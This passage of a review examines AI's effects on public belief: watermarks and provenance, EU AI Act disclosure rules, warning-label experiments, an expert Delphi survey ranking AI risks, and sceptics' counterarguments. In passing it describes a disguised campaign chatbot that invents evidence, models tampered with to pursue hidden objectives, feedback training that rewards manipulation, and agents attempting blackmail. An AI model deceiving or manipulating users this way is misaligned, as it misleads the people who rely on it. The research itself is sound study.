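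But a screenshot doesn't carry the record, and a platform may strip it out when someone uploads the file. A missing record therefore proves little, especially while most genuine footage has none. Someone can also get a valid record for a fake by pointing a signing camera at a screen that is playing it. And if people come to expect records, they may find it easier to dismiss witnesses with older phones.

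A *watermark* is a signal in the content itself. Google's Veo 3 embeds an invisible one called SynthID in its videos. Visible marks are much easier to remove. Researchers cropped them off clips from Veo 3.1 for *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026).

Text can carry a statistical watermark. In one method, a secret key divides the possible next words into "green" and "red" halves at each step, and the model slightly favours green. Ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 green ones, and the chance of getting 140 by accident is less than one in ten million. But a 20-word post with the same proportion, 14 green words, is weak evidence of a watermark, because about one in 17 ordinary posts of that length would have at least that many. Paraphrasing also weakens the signal by replacing many of the green words.

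Any watermark also works only if the developer uses it, and people who run open models on their own computers can switch it off. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not released a text watermarking tool and had said it was wary of stigmatising people who rely on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native English speakers.

### What EU law requires

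Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report. It contains several duties:

- Companies that provide chatbots must make sure users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Companies that provide generators must mark their output in a form that software can detect.
- People and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. A similar duty covers some AI-written text on matters of public interest, with an exception for text that has had human review and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

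The starting date may differ between generators. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks.

The chatbot rule requires the kind of disclosure that made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The disguised voter guide could comply by telling the resident she is talking to an AI and still call itself neutral. Article 5's ban on manipulation might apply, but only if significant harm were likely.

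Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's separate rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor. Persuasive chatbots would have to disclose their purpose and instructions as well as their sponsor. This seems to fit the evidence better, but a campaign willing to disguise its chatbot might also lie in the disclosure, so regulators would need the power to inspect the real instructions.

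### What warnings cost

DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment is the clearest test of whether a warning also makes accurate information less persuasive. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Without a warning, 34% of participants abandoned their belief, compared with 22% after the strongest warning. That warning also slightly reduced participants' trust in AI chatbots and their willingness to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

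Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, which is mildly encouraging. But people can trust AI as much as before and still reject something true that a chatbot tells them. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that their experiment didn't test accurate corrections or other beneficial persuasion. Persuasion halved in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but they didn't separate accurate claims from false ones, so participants may have been less persuaded by accurate claims too.

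The evidence on AI labels is mixed. Gallegos and colleagues tested messages whose factual errors they had corrected, and an AI label didn't make people judge them less accurate. But *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes research in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive. Wittenberg and colleagues tested only misleading images, but they cite a study in which an AI label reduced belief in both true and false headlines, because people assumed that AI had made up the whole story.

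How much harm a warning does depends on who receives it. A warning on every chatbot would also make people doubt an ordinary assistant that gives the correct £12 charge. A rule that made campaigns disclose their chatbots' instructions would not affect that assistant, though it could still lead people to reject a campaign's accurate claims.

Limiting the chatbot instead of warning the user has a similar drawback. Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI less persuasive by holding it to human message length and typing speed, which worked without users having to notice anything. But a chatbot limited to short messages also has less room for true and useful facts.

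## Which of these risks do researchers put first?

Researchers disagree about how high to rank AI's effects on public belief. In a 2026 study of 272 experts on AI risk, accidental false information ranked fifth of 24 risks for severity, and deliberate disinformation was the third most common top concern. Many political scientists think such fears are exaggerated, because most people pay little attention to political messages and seldom change their minds for long. This is a strong argument against the claim that AI propaganda will swing national elections, but a weaker one against concerns about errors and slant in the assistants that people already consult.

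### How 272 experts rated the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times. Between rounds, they see the whole group's ratings and anonymous reasons, so they can correct misunderstandings and reconsider their answers without deferring to the most famous experts. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

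For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Someone who gave 15 points to minor harm, 35 to substantial, 40 to severe and 10 to catastrophic would have a mean severity of:

(0.15 × 2) + (0.35 × 3) + (0.40 × 4) + (0.10 × 5) = 3.45

They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the five most severe risks under business as usual.

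| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The severity scores are so close that their order means little. False information differs more clearly in its chance of catastrophe, which was the lowest of the five. Its average severity score is high because experts thought it was likely to cause serious harm short of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, its chance of catastrophe fell below 10%, while dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralisation all stayed above 10%.

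"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to society, such as a "global breakdown of truth and trust". On the same scale, election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns counted as only "minor" harm to democratic norms. A score of 3.44 therefore implies that experts expected harm considerably worse than the fakes and propaganda investigators have documented so far.

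### Why the experts' top concerns were different

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts which three risks worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). False information was not among the top five.

The definitions explain part of the difference. "False information" covers errors that AI systems spread by accident, such as the assistant's £5 figure for the congestion charge. "Disinformation and influence" covers deliberate uses, such as the campaign chatbot's invented asthma study, as well as surveillance and censorship. "Loss of consensus reality" means that personalised AI misinformation leaves people in separate bubbles with few shared facts. "Dangerous capabilities" also includes the ability to persuade and manipulate.

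An expert who worried about AI and public belief could therefore choose among several overlapping risks, so votes were spread across them. Between 22.1% and 43.7% of the panel chose disinformation, loss of consensus reality or both, depending on how many chose both. If few chose both, more experts chose at least one of these two risks than chose weapons and cyberattacks.

The two rankings also came from different groups of experts. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so 71 were eligible to rate false information, but everyone could choose any risk as a top concern. Specialists may see harms that others miss, or they may overrate the risks in their own subject. Concern can also reflect what is in the news, or things the severity scale leaves out. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity.

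Asking people to choose three risks also produces much lower figures than asking about each risk separately, because someone can be extremely concerned about ten risks but choose only three. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a large survey of AI researchers in which 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information, and 79% about manipulation of public opinion.

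### Opinions, not frequencies

The 12.8% is an average of experts' beliefs, with a 95% interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. The interval shows how much the average might vary with a different set of similar experts, but it doesn't account for how far the experts might all be wrong. Nobody could calculate the probability from past cases, because AI misinformation has never caused a catastrophe on this scale.

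Saeri and colleagues give several reasons to treat their survey's estimates with caution. Their experts know about AI risks but have no record of accurate forecasting, and subject specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. Two experts who gave the same estimate may also have had different disasters in mind, such as $100 billion in losses for one and the collapse of democracy for the other.

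Smaller or less specialised surveys also rank information risks high, but they have similar limits. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compared the views of the public and AI practitioners, and found that information integrity was the most negatively viewed of AI's effects on society. The 21 experts surveyed for *The Verification Crisis* (2026) rated deepfake video the most threatening type of AI content. One of them, an AI researcher, argued instead that personalised persuasion by text threatens democracy more, because people can debunk a fake video. Persuasion experiments partly support that view, although chatbots barely need personal data to be persuasive.

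### What the International AI Safety Report treats as established

The *International AI Safety Report* doesn't rank risks, but it separates strong evidence from weak. Bengio and colleagues consider it established that conversations with AI can change people's beliefs in experiments, and that AI is often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans. In one trivia experiment with money at stake, AI shifted people's beliefs about the right answer by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for human persuaders.

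They also consider it well documented that criminals and political operators try to influence people with AI. But they find little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or that it works better than human manipulation outside the laboratory. In one of the few real-world measurements they cite, consumer complaints were an estimated 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation if AI had written them. Because a company has to deal with its complaints, this result is weak evidence about messages that must compete for attention.

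Bengio and colleagues list other gaps in the evidence, including how AI manipulation works, whether AI can instil false beliefs as easily as true ones, and what part social media platforms play in spreading AI output. Since they published in February 2026, Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments have narrowed the gap on false beliefs. The lack of evidence from everyday life remains the largest gap.

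### The sceptics' case

Simon and Altay argue that AI misinformation can do much damage only if AI adds more falsehood than reliable information, people see the falsehood, and it then persuades them. They consider getting people to see it the main bottleneck, because people have limited time and already ignore most of what is available.

They also argue that the amount of misinformation people consume depends more on demand than on supply. Most of it goes to a small group who look for it and could already find plenty online before generative AI. Better fakes won't necessarily have more influence, because the source matters more than the production quality. A blurry phone video shared by the BBC will have far more effect than a polished one from an unknown account.

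Their best evidence comes from election campaigns. Candidates and their supporters spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections, yet an earlier analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on which candidate people chose in general elections. Another experiment delivered an average of 754 advertisements to each of about 1.7 million persuadable voters over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. If AI only makes this kind of persuasion cheaper, it may not change many votes.

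Later evidence has weakened some of Simon and Altay's other points. In 2025 they could reasonably write that chatbots weren't necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, and that chatbots might be more persuasive when the evidence supported their case. Newer chatbots have outperformed campaign advertisements in experiments and argued successfully for conspiracy theories.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI persuasion is real and mentions the finding that chatbots beat experienced fundraisers at getting donations. Simon now calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting people's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The sceptical case is now narrower, since it depends mostly on these two difficulties and much less on any weakness in the technology.

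Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, also predict that most people will keep consuming little political news, and that AI will reinforce existing habits more than change them. David Rand, who has worked on several of the main persuasion experiments, described a similar divide in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. He said the public worries a lot about AI and elections, while political scientists tend to think opinions are very hard to change.

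The sceptics Simon and Altay fear that the focus on AI draws attention away from voter disenfranchisement, intimidation of election officials and politicians who lie. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that careless use of AI by governments, parties and news organisations could erode trust in them. Even if AI did little harm, trust could fall because people might come to believe that politicians were using it to rig elections, so exaggerated warnings about AI could contribute to the loss of trust.

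### Replies based on scale, control and future capability

The difficulty of getting people's attention mainly affects those who have to find an audience, not companies whose assistants already have one. Few people use assistants for politics so far, but the 8% of American adults who reported doing so in Pew's election survey represent more than 20 million people.

The demand argument doesn't apply well to assistants either. It explains why a committed conspiracy theorist reads conspiracy theories, but someone who asks an assistant about the congestion charge wants the correct price. The argument doesn't show that ordinary users are safe from errors they didn't look for, so it offers little reassurance about accidental false information, the information risk that the experts ranked in their top five for severity.

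Simon and Altay's own account of trust also suggests that assistants could become more influential. They argue that people accept what journalists and scientists tell them because these sources have proved competent. In a survey they cite, only 27% of people trusted generative AI for news and information about politics, but they expect this trust to grow as models become more accurate. A more accurate assistant would inform people better most of the time, but people would also be more likely to accept its remaining errors and any slant its owner added.

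Concentrated control raises a different problem because a company that runs a popular assistant has no opponent inside the conversation. A field experiment on campaigning, by contrast, measures the effect of extra messages in a contest where both sides are already advertising. The Delphi panel ranked power centralisation fourth for severity and second among top concerns, though the experts were rating concentrated wealth and power in general, not control over information.

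A small group might also gain this control without the company's knowledge. Bengio and colleagues describe the worry that someone could tamper with a model during development to give it a hidden objective. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established whether such tampering is feasible in practice, and some researchers expect security measures to prevent it. Control would not guarantee influence either, since Velez and colleagues found in an eight-week experiment that discreet persuasion by an assistant barely changed people's opinions.

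Future systems may be able to do more than talk. Bengio and colleagues suggest several ways in which the risk could grow:

- training on users' feedback could reward models for manipulating them;
- AI browsers could see more of what people do and have more influence over it;
- agents could research a target, send presents or attempt blackmail;
- users could become more emotionally attached to AI and rely on it more for advice.

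Evidence about advertisements shows little about an agent that does these things, or about a swarm of AI personas that fakes a consensus. But there is also little evidence that such systems would manipulate people on a large scale. Bengio and colleagues themselves say the risks could rise sharply or level off.

A last reply is that propaganda can succeed without persuading anyone. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) report in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russian influence operations now aim to change what people talk about and rarely try to change what they believe. Researchers at Clemson University tracked invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. Someone who looks up a supposed scandal and decides it is false has still spent time thinking about Zelenskyy and corruption, though a persuasion experiment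 would record no effect on that person's beliefs.

Simon and Altay could accept much of this, since they agree that the media can influence which issues people think about. But attention still limits this effect, because a story can't change what people discuss if nobody notices it.

### Does misinformation cause distrust or result from it?

The argument about AI reflects an older dispute among psychologists over whether misinformation drives mistrust and polarisation or is a symptom of them. MediaWell, a research guide from the Social Science Research Council, summarises this dispute. Ecker, Tay and colleagues argued in 2025 that misinformation "must not be ignored". Altay and Mercier replied in 2026 that it is a symptom, and Tay, van der Linden and colleagues answered that it is both a symptom and a cause.

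The symptom view fits Simon and Altay's emphasis on demand. They point out, for example, that people with unfavourable views of vaccines are much more likely to visit vaccine-sceptical websites. But this pattern can't show which came first, because the websites may also have made those views more negative.

Saying "both" doesn't settle how much misinformation matters. Suppose a genuine scandal at the council raises the resident's distrust of it by 10 points. Each extra point of distrust leads her to read half a false story more about the council, and each false story adds another 0.4 points. The loop feeds itself until her distrust has risen by:

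10 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 12.5 points

Removing every false story would prevent 2.5 of those points, or a fifth of the rise, so the council would do better to deal with the scandal. But if each story added 1.6 points, her distrust would rise by 10 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 1.6) = 50 points, and removing the stories would prevent four-fifths of that rise. The best response therefore depends on how much distrust each story adds, even though misinformation is both a symptom and a cause in each case.

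Researchers therefore need to measure both whether false stories lower trust and whether low trust leads people to look for false stories. They could reduce some people's exposure to false stories for several months and see whether their trust recovers. They could also test whether people look for fewer false stories after an institution tries to earn their trust, for example by publishing its figures and answering questions about them. Most AI experiments measure neither effect, because they show people a message and record what they think minutes later.

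AI could also weaken the link between distrust and exposure to false information. If an assistant gives false information to someone who trusts the council and only wants to know the price, her attitudes don't explain her exposure. Studies of people who seek out conspiracy websites would miss her, so researchers also need to study the answers people get to ordinary questions.

### What researchers want to study next

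Published agendas describe basic questions as still open, but they draw on different sources. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports on a meeting of researchers and policy experts held days before the US midterms. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports on a survey of experts about threats and countermeasures.

| Source | Questions it gives priority |
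|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | How AI influences people in realistic conditions and over long relationships |
| Bode and Groome | How reliable and effective AI is in elections, and what support election officials need |
| Loth and colleagues | Which combinations of medium and subject are most dangerous, and which countermeasures work |
| MediaWell | How campaigns spread across platforms and languages, and how local communities can respond |
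| Saeri and colleagues | Which measures would reduce each risk, and how practical they are |

AI researchers generally begin by asking what a model can do to a user, while disinformation researchers ask how messages reach an audience. The second approach deserves more attention now, because the main disagreement between the sceptics and their critics is about reach, and further experiments showing that chatbots can persuade paid participants would add little.

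Countermeasures also need more research. MediaWell's *New Synthesis Report* describes a meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment of how AI-made misinformation affects people's judgement and what can reduce its influence. The meta-analysis combined 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants, fewer than half as many as in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 persuasion study. Loth and colleagues found that experts disagree about how to fight AI disinformation but agree that health and politics need different solutions, so a countermeasure that works in one field needs separate testing in the other.

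### How money, data and geography limit the evidence

Researchers can't always study the questions they consider most important. MediaWell reports that funders are changing their priorities and access to data is shrinking. Jackson adds that the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations. This leaves the public more dependent on AI companies' own reports.

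Persuasion experiments are so common partly because a team can run one with just a chatbot and some paid participants. Researchers need data from social media platforms to study how a false story spreads. To measure how often people ask chatbots about politics, they need records of private conversations, which AI companies can choose not to release.

European law may help with the first problem. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to get data from the largest platforms, and MediaWell lists a 2026 paper about it titled *Finally, Access*. But researchers with access to social media posts still wouldn't see what chatbots tell people in private.

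Most of the largest persuasion experiments recruited people in the UK or the US. The results may not hold elsewhere, since Lin and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues found differences between countries. The Delphi study has a similar imbalance. Of the 211 experts whose region it records, 79% were from Europe or North America, three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa.

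MediaWell also summarises a critique by Ong and Jackson, who argue that the frameworks behind a decade of counter-disinformation funding are disconnected from the Global South. They call for community-led work that fits local conditions. A method designed for public posts on X, for instance, may be of little use where people get their news from radio or private messages.

The sceptical case has the same geographic limits. Simon and Altay restrict their argument to broadly democratic countries, and part of the argument depends on people having a few trusted news outlets that don't use AI to mislead them. They accept that AI content could have more influence where little other information is available. An operation with its own local outlet can also get attention more easily, such as the Russian one that used a radio station in the Central African Republic.
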